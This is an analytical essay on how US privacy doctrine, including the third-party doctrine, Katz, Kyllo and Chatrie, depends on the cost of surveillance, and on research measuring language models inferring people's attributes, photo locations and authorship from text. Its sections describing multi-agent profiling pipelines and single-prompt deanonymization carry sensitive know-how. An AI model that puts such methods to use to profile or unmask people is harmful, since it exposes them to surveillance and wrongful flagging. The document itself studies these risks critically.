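# Legal standards that weaken as AI makes inference cheap

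## How a legal standard can depend on cost

A cost-dependent standard is a legal test whose practical effect depends on how hard or expensive some act is. Privacy law has many of them. For example, American police may watch anyone in the street, and anyone may read most court files. For a long time these permissions troubled few people, because watching and reading took hours of paid work that hardly anyone had time for. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of that work, and lawyers disagree about what happens to the privacy protection that the effort provided.

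In 2005, the FBI suspected Antoine Jones of trafficking narcotics, and agents attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep he drove and followed it for 28 days (Faegre Drinker, 2012). In the resulting Supreme Court case, *United States v. Jones*, Justice Alito (2012) wrote that the same tracking would once have required "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance". Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Such a team would probably have broken no constitutional rule, because the majority kept to the understanding that merely looking at someone is not a search. But the law had little need to forbid month-long tailing, since police budgets already ruled it out in all but a few cases.

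### Searches, warrants and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" (text reprinted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). It also sets the terms for a warrant, a judge's written permission to search. Officers must swear to facts that amount to probable cause (roughly, good grounds to expect evidence of a crime), and the warrant must describe the place they will search and the things they are looking for.

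Whether the Fourth Amendment applies then depends on what counts as a "search". The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives two ways the government can conduct one. It can obtain information by physically intruding on a protected area, or it can violate an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society recognizes as reasonable. If officers do neither, the Amendment does not apply, and they need no warrant or suspicion.

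Two rules leave a great deal of information outside the Fourth Amendment's protection. The first is the public-exposure rule, under which the Constitution does not protect what a person knowingly shows to the public. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, trace this rule to a 1967 Supreme Court opinion. In 1983 the Court applied it to a driver's movements on public roads. The second is the third-party doctrine, which applies to records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine*, it rests on two decisions of the 1970s, in which the Court held that people have no protected expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily hand to someone else. Bank records and dialed phone numbers are the standard examples.

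The doctrine has since weakened. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a bank-robbery case, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone-location history from Google, even if it covers only about two hours. The Court did not abolish the doctrine, but NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) finds its future for digital records in serious doubt.

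### Collecting, compiling and inferring

Surveillance involves several kinds of work, each with its own cost. Agents collect when they record that the Jeep was at a certain corner at noon. They compile when they put a month of these positions into one file, perhaps with phone bills. They infer when they use the file to work out a fact that nobody stated. For instance, if the Jeep is parked outside a cancer clinic every second Tuesday, they may infer that the driver is having chemotherapy.

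Hartzog and Selinger's notion of obscurity accounts for this difference, because it covers how hard information is to understand as well as how hard it is to find. A file can be easy to get and still be safe in practice because nobody has the time to make sense of it. They claim only that when information is hard to acquire or interpret, people won't do the detective work unless they think it is worth the time and money. That protects most people most of the time, but not against a determined enemy with money.

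Constitutional doctrine mostly concerns how the government collects information. Under both definitions above, a search happens when the government gets the information. What an analyst later infers from lawfully acquired records has usually raised no separate constitutional question.

### What happens when the cost falls

Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, treats law as one of four things that restrain conduct, along with markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world. All of them work by making conduct costly. The legal part of the cost Surden takes from the economics of crime: the chance of detection, times the chance that a court imposes the sanction, times the size of the sanction. Put together, this gives a simple model. Someone performs an act when

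V > C + L,

where V is the expected value of the act to that person, C is what it costs to carry out, and L is the expected legal penalty. For police, L is seldom a fine. It is the trouble of getting a warrant and the risk that a court will throw out the evidence. Where the act is lawful and needs no warrant, L is zero and C does all the restraining. If C then falls, people do more of the act although no rule has changed.

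*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost C of covertly tracking one vehicle around the clock, as in the Jones investigation. It prices an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, based on salary and benefits. Following the vehicle with five agents in five cars, enough to cover every direction the target might turn, costs $275 an hour, including fuel. With a GPS tracker, two agents spend an hour installing the device and another hour removing it, and the service fee is about $40 a month.

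| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Phone location supplied by T-Mobile | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location supplied by Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

Suppose that investigators would pay up to $20,000 to know where a suspect drives for a month. They would not track the suspect with cars, which costs $184,800, but they would with GPS, which costs $240. The same is true of any investigation worth between $240 and $184,800, and most investigations presumably fall in that range. Penalties alone could keep tracking at its earlier level only if the law raised L by $184,560 per target.

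A warrant application costs far less than that. A warrant requirement restrains police differently, because a judge should refuse an application without probable cause however much the police would spend. The old price had limited tracking to cases important enough to justify the expense. Alito noticed this, and left open whether the same tracking would violate anyone's expectations of privacy in the investigation of an extraordinary offense, where police might have paid for it all along. In the model, V exceeded C in those cases even at the old price.

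GPS tracking affects the scale of surveillance more than it affects any one case. After the Jones ruling, the FBI said it had some 3,000 GPS trackers deployed. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following as many targets by car would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the Bureau employed. They understate the gap by treating every agent as on duty day and night. With the fifty-hour week they use elsewhere in the essay, round-the-clock coverage would take about 50,000 agents.

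Bankston and Soltani use these numbers to propose a rule of thumb for courts that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the surveillance would cost without it. The beeper, which the Supreme Court had let police use on public roads in the 1980s, made pursuit about 2.6 times cheaper, so it passes. GPS was about 295 times cheaper than the beeper, so it fails. The rule's fit with the precedents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bankston and Soltani chose the threshold with those precedents in view, and they concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They also compare each technique only with the generation before it, so four successive fivefold savings would cut the cost by a factor of 625 without any single step reaching the threshold, unless a court chose to consider the steps together.

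Their figures also leave out equipment and, more important here, the cost of reviewing the data. At $50 an hour, an agent who spends five hours reading the Jeep's log costs more than the 28 days of tracking that produced it. GPS made collecting the data nearly free but left reading it expensive, and AI lowers the cost of reading.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that legal protections weaken as AI improves can be set out as follows.

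1. The cost of watching people, and of compiling and interpreting what one learns, supplied part of the protection they had.
2. AI removes much of that cost.
3. The legal test takes its measure from what is currently feasible, so it gives way as more becomes feasible.
4. Neither courts nor legislatures correct the drift in time.

If all four premises are true, people lose protection that nobody decided to take away. The argument fails if any one of them is false, or at least applies only to the laws for which all four are true.

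The tracking figures are good evidence for premise 1, and Surden explains why the dependence is easy to miss. As long as something keeps unwanted conduct rare, lawmakers have no reason to ask what it is, so the lack of a statute is poor evidence that anyone chose to leave an interest unprotected. Everybody would know that people had lost a right if Congress repealed a privacy law, but there is no vote to notice when a machine removes a cost that gave the same protection. However, cost can prevent legitimate conduct as well as harmful conduct. The expense of searching paper court files stopped both identity thieves and honest historians. The fact that cost once prevented a practice therefore does not show that people had any claim to be free of it, and Surden leaves that judgment to policymakers.

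Premise 2 is a claim about prices, and the forum post *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives the reasoning behind it. Cheap machine intelligence allows more recording, more processing of those recordings, and better interpretation. If a language model can review phone records for "pennies on the dollar", police might sensibly review a hundred times as many. This is conjecture, with no measured costs or error rates behind it. A reader's comment beneath the post gives an example of the effort such work takes without AI. In a university game of mock assassination, the commenter learned a target's name at nine in the morning, found her course on Facebook, used the public timetable to work out which lecture she had to attend, and caught her leaving it at ten. All of this information was public, so the only obstacle was an hour's effort by a bright student.

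Alito supported Premise 3 when he warned that the expectation-of-privacy test assumes a person with stable expectations, although technology can change them. People who dislike a new intrusion may come to accept it as inevitable. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) goes further, arguing that privacy rules set their thresholds by social norms, that people get used to observation, and that the law speeds this up by ignoring each small encroachment. This reasoning has a gap, because a test that follows norms changes only if the norms change with the technology, and they may not. Alito added that alarm at a new intrusion can also lead to a statute. Congress passed a comprehensive wiretapping law soon after the Court brought eavesdropping under the Fourth Amendment.

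That example also counts against premise 4, as do the Court's own decisions. All nine Justices found a search in *Jones*, though on different grounds, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that judges regularly tighten the rules when technology favors the police, which Kerr calls equilibrium adjustment. So the premise depends on the words "in time". The robbery behind *Chatrie* took place in May 2019, and the ruling came in June 2026. By then, NC Criminal Law reports, Google had stopped keeping location histories on its servers, so the same kind of warrant served on Google would find nothing. Seven years is a long time in this field, though Chatrie had some protection in the meantime because the police did have a warrant.

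### Standards that move the other way

Under the model, whether cheaper technology weakens a legal protection depends on whose act becomes cheaper and on how cost figures in the rule. In the tailing example, the law allowed the act, and the expense, which was not part of the law, prevented it. Other standards include cost in their terms.

American trade-secret law has such a standard. It protects a firm's secret formula or design only if the information is not "readily ascertainable" by proper means, which include reverse engineering (buying the product and taking it apart to learn how it works). If this takes a rival's engineers a year, the firm has a strong claim to a secret. If software can do it in an afternoon, the information starts to look readily ascertainable, and the firm may lose its protection without any change in the statute, even against someone who stole the plans. Surden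 expected the cost dynamic to reach intellectual property, and here it works against the owner.

The duty of care in negligence law, by contrast, can require more as precautions get cheaper. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the storm warnings that would have sent them into harbor. The owners argued that they had followed custom, since few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because an adequate radio cost little by then and a whole trade may be slow to adopt a precaution. The duty was still one of reasonable care, as it had been before tugs could carry radios, but reasonable care now included buying one.

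## What AI can infer about people, at what cost and with what errors

According to premise 2, AI removes much of the cost of inferring things about people, a cost that GPS had not removed. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text) make these inferences, and how much it costs.

### From scattered posts to a personal attribute

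In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a comment that a user might post on the discussion site Reddit, about a nasty intersection on the way to work where there is always a wait to make a hook turn. The comment named no city, but GPT-4 inferred that the user was in Melbourne, because a hook turn, a right turn from the left-hand lane, is used mainly there.

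Inferring personal details from someone's whole posting history takes four steps: retrieving the posts, extracting the few that bear on the question, forming a hypothesis that would explain them, and checking it against the rest. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divided these steps among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A retriever downloads posts in batches of ten. An extractor looks for personal details and records each one with a confidence score and the passage that supports it. In the paper's example, a user choosing a car worries about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, and the extractor records this as a clue to his height. A summarizer compares the new records with the profile so far and resolves contradictions. After each round, a strategist decides whether to fetch more posts or stop.

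Staab and colleagues used one prompt for each of 520 public Reddit profiles, asking for the author's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Two of the researchers labelled the same profiles by hand, using a search engine. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, with rates ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers needed about 112 hours, worth some $2,250 at $20 an hour, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

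The 85.5% figure measures agreement with two careful readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users their age or income. It covers only the 1,066 attributes, out of a possible 4,160, that those readers could infer with reasonable certainty. The experiment did not measure how accurate the guesses were for the other three-quarters. The paper's higher figure of 95% counts a model as correct if any of its three guesses is right. That figure is even less informative, because three guesses can easily cover every option for an attribute such as sex. The number of guesses made a large difference in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), where models correctly inferred how often someone receives social or emotional support in 81.1% of cases with three guesses, but in only 39.6% with one.

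*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had better evidence of the truth, because its 208 Reddit users had stated their own age or sex in the tags beside their usernames. The researchers deleted comments that gave the answer away and then tried three methods, all running on GPT-4o. Their own system, which links clues from different posts in a graph, got 84.6% of the ages and sexes right. For each answer it cited a median of about 3% of the user's posts, or roughly a dozen comments from someone who had written 450. A human reader would need hours to find those few revealing comments among hundreds. Given only the cited posts, a model could still infer the attribute about half the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts.

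The same experiment casts doubt on the value of elaborate agents. Du and colleagues had reported that their four agents clearly beat the single prompt. For example, with GPT-4 the agents raised accuracy on occupation from 73.9% to 95.4% on invented profiles. Khan and colleagues found no such advantage with GPT-4o. On invented profiles, the single prompt scored 88.7% and the agents 88.3%. On the real Reddit users, the single prompt reached 92.1%, though it failed on seven people whose histories were too long for the model to process at once. The agents finished only 144 of the 208 users. If this holds generally, someone could profile strangers with little more than a good model and a paragraph of instructions.

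Deleting the obvious clues gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that masked every place name it could find, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86% before masking. People are also poor judges of what they reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans which snippets of text would let a model infer something personal, and they did only a little better than chance.

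### Locating photos and recognizing writers

AI can infer where a photograph was taken by a similar process. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly named the place. A model first lists the visible clues, then narrows its answer from a broad region to a spot on the map. It identifies the region mostly from climate, terrain and vegetation, and the street from small local details. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within one kilometer and 58.5% within 25 kilometers, for about 17 cents a photo. That is about 67 cents for each photo placed within a kilometer, but the user doesn't know which answers are that accurate. All but 46 of the photos came from existing collections, so some may have been in the model's training data.

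Older tests of photo location had a related flaw. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of them, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, so a program could do well by recognizing the photographer. After the researchers removed the overlap from two of these tests, two general-purpose models took the top places, and the specialized systems that had ranked highest fell to third and fourth. Anyone with a chatbot subscription may therefore have a better tool for locating photos than the specialized systems.

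A model can recognize an author without retrieving anything if it learned from enough of that person's writing in training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so someone who wants fewer mistakes can discard the less confident answers.

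AI's ability to identify a writer from a text depends heavily on how familiar the writer is to the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, 20% of those by writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by writers it rated as unknown. Journalists found the same pattern when they tested their own writing. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 recognized her from 125 unpublished words, and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom the same model identified from 124 words of a eulogy. Both have published a great deal, and the model failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) finds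 open-source models still too weak for reliable attribution, so for now AI makes identifying authors cheaper mainly through a few companies' products.

The measured prices are as follows.

| Task | Cost with AI | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attributes from one Reddit profile, GPT-4 (Staab and colleagues) | $0.04 | $4.30 |
| Open-ended profile of one Twitter user, GPT-4 agents (Du and colleagues) | $0.59 | about $30 |
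| Location of one photo, Gemini-3-Flash (Shi and colleagues) | $0.17 | no figure |
| Whether a person or an AI wrote one document, GPT-6.1 Sol (Desai and colleagues) | $0.03 | no figure |

In the two rows that allow a comparison, AI cut the cost by a factor of 50 to 100. Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb for tracking set the threshold at a factor of ten. The GPT-4 prices are old, and Staab and colleagues noted a threefold price cut soon after their experiment.

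### Can AI infer everything from everything?

Some privacy scholars take results like these to mean that a good enough AI could derive any fact about a person from any other. If they are right, laws that give special protection to data about health, religion or sexual orientation would be easy to get around, because a company could infer from shopping records what it may not collect. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the term "privacy nihilism" for giving up on data categories for this reason, and they think its factual premise is false. They argue that many of the celebrated inferences rest on "conceptual overfitting", in which developers take whatever data they have, attach a complicated concept to it, and never explain why the data should bear on the concept.

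A well-known study claimed to find markers of depression in the colors of people's Instagram photos. The researchers paid online workers to fill in a standard questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy by their answers, and trained a classifier on their photos. Clinicians use such questionnaires only as an aid alongside interviews, medical history and physical examinations, so the classifier had at best learned to predict a questionnaire score.

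Errors accumulate when a system bases one inference on another, a practice Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. One study used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then used that movement to infer an emotion. If each step is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both steps are right only 64% of the time.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum also object to treating a high accuracy score as proof that a system works. A classifier that guesses from a face whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican, and gets 72% right, may sound impressive, but nobody has said how high the score would have to be to prove that it works, and they admit that they cannot say either. A program that beats chance on people it has never seen must have found some correlation, but without a theory to explain the correlation, nobody can tell when it will break down. For example, if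 a program infers depression from the colors in people's photos, a new camera that renders colors more warmly might lead it to stop classifying thousands of people as depressed, even though their health had not changed.

This objection applies much more strongly to the depression study than to the hook turn. Where someone lives is a definite fact, and anyone can look up where drivers make hook turns. Age, occupation and authorship also have right answers. Depression, emotion and ethnicity are harder to establish, because the "truth" in the training data is often a questionnaire score or the majority vote of paid labelers. Inferences about them from photo colors, faces or motion sensors are not valid unless someone can show why the data should reveal the trait. Engelmann and Nissenbaum therefore narrow premise 2 without refuting it, and they concede that AI does strain rules that protect information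 only by its type.

Inferences about definite facts can also fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six leading models with a writer who did not fit the stereotype of that age. It found that the models misjudged the writer's age and that their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The hypothesis step is prone to this error because it relies on what people of a certain kind usually write. It works worst for unusual people, who may have the most reason to want privacy.

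### When the trait is rare

Even a valid inference can be wrong about most of the people it singles out. For example, if 1% of a million people have a trait, a classifier that gives the right answer for 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who don't would correctly flag about 9,500 people and wrongly flag about 49,500.

| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
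| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about five people wrongly for each one it flags rightly, so a flagged person has only a 16% chance of having the trait. In general, the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of people with the trait, s is the share of those people whom the classifier catches, and f is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. When p is small, nearly everything depends on f.

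Published accuracy figures often conceal this, because researchers tend to test on groups in which the trait is common. A footnote to *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives an example. In 2018, a neural network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photos with about 80% accuracy, but half of the faces in the test belonged to gay people. In a test of that kind, the 95% classifier would be right about 95% of the people it flagged. (Critics of the study also argued that the network had picked up styling choices, not anything biological.)

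When a system makes very few false alarms, most of its flags can be correct even if what it looks for is rare. When Desai and colleagues tested whether models could spot AI-written text, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of it and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. At those rates, if 1% of a million documents were AI-written, the model would flag about 9,700 correctly and about 100 wrongly. On more recent news articles, the apparent false alarm rate rose to 0.5%, which would increase the wrong flags to nearly 5,000.

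Cross-checking can compensate for a weaker classifier, but only if the second check makes different mistakes. A second test with the same 95% accuracy and independent errors would cut the 59,000 flagged people to 11,500, of whom 78% would have the trait. If the same model reads the same posts again, it will probably repeat its mistakes. A careful user would have a person check the flagged profiles instead. At the prices Staab and colleagues paid, screening a million profiles costs about $38,000, and human review of the 59,000 flagged ones costs about $250,000. The total is still far below the $4.3 million it would take to do everything by hand. But human review makes up most of that total, so anyone who wants to save money will be tempted to leave it out.

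### Why people use inferences that are often wrong

An organization can benefit from a list even if most of the names on it are wrong. In the example, one in six flagged people has the trait, compared with one in a hundred in the population. For an advertiser, or for police looking for leads, that is much better than choosing at random. In Surden's terms, errors reduce V, the value of the inference to whoever makes it, but if the cost C is a few cents, even a small V can exceed it. This calculation leaves out the harm to the 49,500 people wrongly flagged.

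Engelmann and Nissenbaum point out that American insurers often use people's credit scores to set their premiums, on the theory that someone careful with money will also be careful with a house or a car. The insurer only needs the correlation to hold on average, even if the theory is wrong about some customers.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, describe a hypothetical case in which an inference does harm although every step is lawful and nobody reveals a secret. A cancer survivor, who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the diagnosis, confides in a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Later the chatbot helps with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer, but refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software puts the applicant in a higher risk class. The software would presumably do the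 same to someone who made the same hospital visits for a bad knee, and that person would pay more because of an illness they never had.

AI can also mistake an author for someone the author knows. When Piper tested Claude on messages from friends with little public writing, it often named other people in the same circle, probably because friends pick up each other's writing habits. An employer who pastes an anonymous workplace review into a chatbot could similarly get the name of the author's closest colleague. Asking the model for its reasons would do little to catch such mistakes, since The Argument reports that Claude's explanations were often nonsense even when it named the right person.

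## The reasonable expectation of privacy

Premise 3 is that the legal test depends on what is currently feasible. For American police searches, the main test comes from the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in *Katz v. United States*. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded 18 minutes of Charles Katz passing on betting information. Until then, the Court had mostly asked whether officers had trespassed. The agents had not trespassed, since the device picked up only sound that reached the outside of the booth, but the Court held that they had still conducted a search.

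Justice Harlan's concurring opinion supplied the test that courts still use. A person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and it must be one "that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable.'" Someone who shuts the door of a phone booth before dialing meets the first condition, unlike someone who shouts into a phone on a crowded bus. Teaching American History's *Katz v. US* notes that in *Jones* the Court described Harlan's test as an addition to the older trespass rule, not a replacement for it. Most of the disagreement since 1967 has been about the word "reasonable."

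### What people expect and what they are entitled to expect

On a descriptive reading, an expectation of privacy is reasonable if people actually hold it, which a good survey could settle. On a normative reading, it is reasonable if people ought to be able to rely on it, whatever they have come to expect. Suppose camera drones have flown over every suburb for ten years, and nine in ten residents now assume that someone is filming their gardens. They no longer have a reasonable expectation of privacy there on the descriptive reading, but a judge who adopts the normative one could still require a warrant, on the ground that people in a free society should not have to put up with such filming.

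*The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (Kugler and Strahilevitz, 2017) points out that the Court has never settled on one approach to deciding which expectations of privacy are reasonable. In 2000 it held that an officer who squeezed a bus passenger's bag had conducted a search, because passengers do not expect such handling. In the 1970s case on bank records, it treated popular expectations as irrelevant. Even when the justices rely on what the public expects, they guess at it without consulting survey data.

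Justice Gorsuch made the same complaint when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. He wrote that "nobody knows" which reading is correct, and that judges are the wrong people to apply either one because they cannot measure what most Americans think and have no authority to enforce their own values. The majority answered that it relies on historical "guideposts", including the principle that the Fourth Amendment should put obstacles in the way of "a too permeating police surveillance". That answer is closer to the normative reading, which matters for premise 3 because the test follows what people have got used to only under the descriptive reading.

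### The circularity argument

If judges do follow actual expectations, surveillance could make itself lawful. The argument runs as follows.

1. A form of surveillance becomes cheap, and police and companies do more of it.
2. People notice and come to expect it.
3. Once most people expect it, society no longer recognizes an expectation of being free of it as reasonable.
4. The surveillance is then not a search, so police can do still more of it without a warrant.

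The justices have known about this problem since the 1970s. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the case on dialed phone numbers, they imagined the government announcing on national television that officers would from then on enter any home without a warrant. Nobody would then expect privacy at home, but the Court said that judges in such a case should ask the normative question of how much privacy people ought to have. Judges can therefore avoid the problem at step 3, at least when the government has deliberately lowered expectations. It is less clear that they would do so when people lowered their own expectations by buying doorbell cameras.

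Step 2 is an empirical claim. Kugler and Strahilevitz tested a version of it by asking whether a court ruling, rather than a technology, changes what people expect. The ruling was *Riley v. California*, in which the Court held in June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. It was unanimous, surprising and front-page news, so if any Fourth Amendment decision could move public expectations, this one should have. The researchers surveyed 4,144 American adults in four separate samples, the first taken two weeks before the ruling and the last two years after it. Participants imagined an arrest for cocaine possession or attempted murder, then said whether the police would need a warrant for each of eight ways of searching the person's phone and eight physical searches, such as opening a backpack.

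| Survey | Participants | Phone searches thought to need a warrant | Physical searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014, two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 66% | 48% |
| July 2014, one week after | 751 | 72% | 50% |
| May–June 2015, one year after | 1,399 | 66% | 47% |
| July–August 2016, two years after | 1,294 | 65% | 48% |

Answers to a second question, about what the arrested person would reasonably expect the police to do, followed the same pattern. The rise in July 2014 came entirely from the 40% of participants who said they had heard of the ruling, and it had disappeared a year later. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that circularity is a myth, at least in the medium term.

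This is good evidence about court rulings, although the researchers acknowledge that *Riley* expanded privacy and that people might respond differently to a ruling that reduced it. A more serious limitation for premise 3 concerns why expectations stayed stable. At the end of the survey, the researchers told everyone what the Court had decided and asked again. Among people who had not known of the ruling, the share of phone searches thought to need a warrant rose from 67% to 84%. Some of them were probably just repeating what they had read a minute earlier, as the researchers warn. But the increase suggests that expectations were stable partly because most people never heard about the ruling or soon forgot it, whereas people don't forget a technology they use every day.

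The survey also contains some evidence about technology. Participants rated other kinds of surveillance from 1 (definitely does not violate reasonable expectations of privacy) to 5 (definitely does). Over the two years, the average for police remotely switching on a suspect's webcam fell from 4.03 to 3.75, and for facial recognition at the Super Bowl it fell from 2.67 to 2.47. Objections to police getting emails from an internet provider also declined. *Riley* cannot explain these changes, since it strengthened privacy protection. The averages for tracking a car by GPS, for phone-location records and for a camera in a public park did not change significantly. If the webcam average kept falling at the same rate, it would take nearly six more years to reach the middle of the scale, but two years of data cannot show whether the decline will continue.

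### Getting used to small intrusions

Some legal scholars think the real danger lies in this slower kind of change. They use the word "nicks" for uses of technology that expose people a little more without doing immediate harm, such as a camera in a pair of glasses or facial recognition in a grocery store. Laws that require proof of harm or treat people as having consented don't address these nicks. Each use then makes the next one seem less strange. Security cameras, for example, once seemed wildly invasive, but hardly anyone notices them now.

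This argument relies on historical examples in which the public gave in. Such examples are easy to pick, but the public does not always give in. Kugler and Strahilevitz cite a 1993 survey in which people still rated police examination of bank records as highly intrusive, although the Court had allowed it for well over a decade. They add that the public never sees most police practices and so has no opportunity to get used to them. That explains the bank records, but it does not apply to a doorbell camera, which people see whenever they visit a neighbor. Habituation is therefore most plausible for consumer products, about which the study of *Riley* provides the least evidence.

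The two sides also disagree about what would count as a problem. Kugler and Strahilevitz want courts to use surveys as evidence, which only requires expectations to stay stable for a few years. If expectations change over a generation to reflect new realities, the researchers write, "this is to the public's credit". People worried about premise 3 fear that slow change. A survey could show that people had stopped objecting to facial recognition, but not whether they had changed their minds or given up.

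### Thermal imaging and "general public use"

The Supreme Court's decision in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) links technology to protection more directly, in a way that does not depend on what anyone expects. A federal agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Growing it indoors takes powerful lamps, which give off heat. In January 1992, the agent and a colleague scanned the house from a car with a thermal imager, and within a few minutes they saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot. They used the scan, some tips and Kyllo's utility bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

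The Court held, five to four, that the scan was itself a search. Under Justice Scalia's rule, police search a home when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the interior that they could otherwise have learned only by entering, "at least where" the technology is "not in general public use". He wrote that the rule was meant to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

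The condition about public use works against that purpose, because it can let privacy fall below its 1791 level as thermal imagers become more common. Scalia took the condition from a 1986 case in which police flew over a fenced backyard at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana growing. The Court had found no search, because private and commercial flights were routine by then. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Kyllo*, called the condition "somewhat perverse", since the threat to privacy presumably grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also doubted that the imager met the condition. The manufacturer had made nearly a thousand units of that model and several thousand of its predecessor, and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. The majority did not specify how many units would have put the imager in general public use.

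Suppose hardware stores start selling thermal cameras to people who want to find drafts. Police could then argue that *Kyllo* no longer covers the same scan of the same house. They might not win, because the words "at least where" leave open what happens when a device is common, and Scalia expressly declined to reexamine the public-use factor in a case where it made no difference. But the clear rule that protected the homeowner would have become an open question only because other people had bought cameras.

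Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, listed prevalence and costliness among the features of a technology that the Court has considered in such cases. These two features can support opposite conclusions. In the location cases, low cost was a reason to find that a search had occurred, and the *Chatrie* majority stressed that police could reconstruct people's movements "with no real effort". Under *Kyllo*, wide availability is a reason to find that no search occurred. Since cheap devices tend to become common, the same fall in price could first strengthen a person's claim to protection and then, some years later, weaken it.

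*Chatrie* suggests that the Court would not let this happen. The government argued that people who switch on Google's location service give up their privacy voluntarily, because only about a third of account holders use it. It conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80% did. The Supreme Court refused to count users in this way, and asked whether people would lose their protection if a popular feature went out of fashion. It also quoted *Kyllo* on preserving the privacy of the founding era, and did not rely on the general-use condition, although nine in ten Americans own a smartphone. But the majority did not overrule that condition, and *Chatrie* concerned the popularity of a service that stores people's records, rather than a tool for looking into their homes, as in *Kyllo*.

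### An AI assistant that infers what happens at home

Suppose police lawfully obtain a year of hourly electricity readings for a house, doorbell footage that a neighbor volunteers, and the owner's public posts. An officer gives all of it to an AI assistant that millions of people use and asks what goes on inside the house. The assistant answers that one person lives there and sleeps until noon, that someone stays over on Fridays, and that something in the garage draws a lot of power for twelve hours a day.

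The police learn far more about the home this way than they did from the hot roof in *Kyllo*, but the rule in that case probably does not cover this method. AI assistants are clearly in general public use, and they are not obviously "sense-enhancing", since they only interpret records. A detective could also have reached the same conclusions in a few weeks without entering the house.

A more basic obstacle is that all nine justices in *Kyllo* agreed that an inference is not a search. Stevens thought it absurd to apply the word to an officer's thought processes, and Scalia replied in a footnote that if this was all Stevens meant, "we certainly agree". The scan was a search because it measured heat. Police may therefore use the assistant even while the general-use condition still applies, as long as they got the records lawfully. Drawing conclusions from those records was never a search, and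 the only protection was the time it took a detective. That time was not part of the legal test, just as the effort of tailing suspects by car was not.

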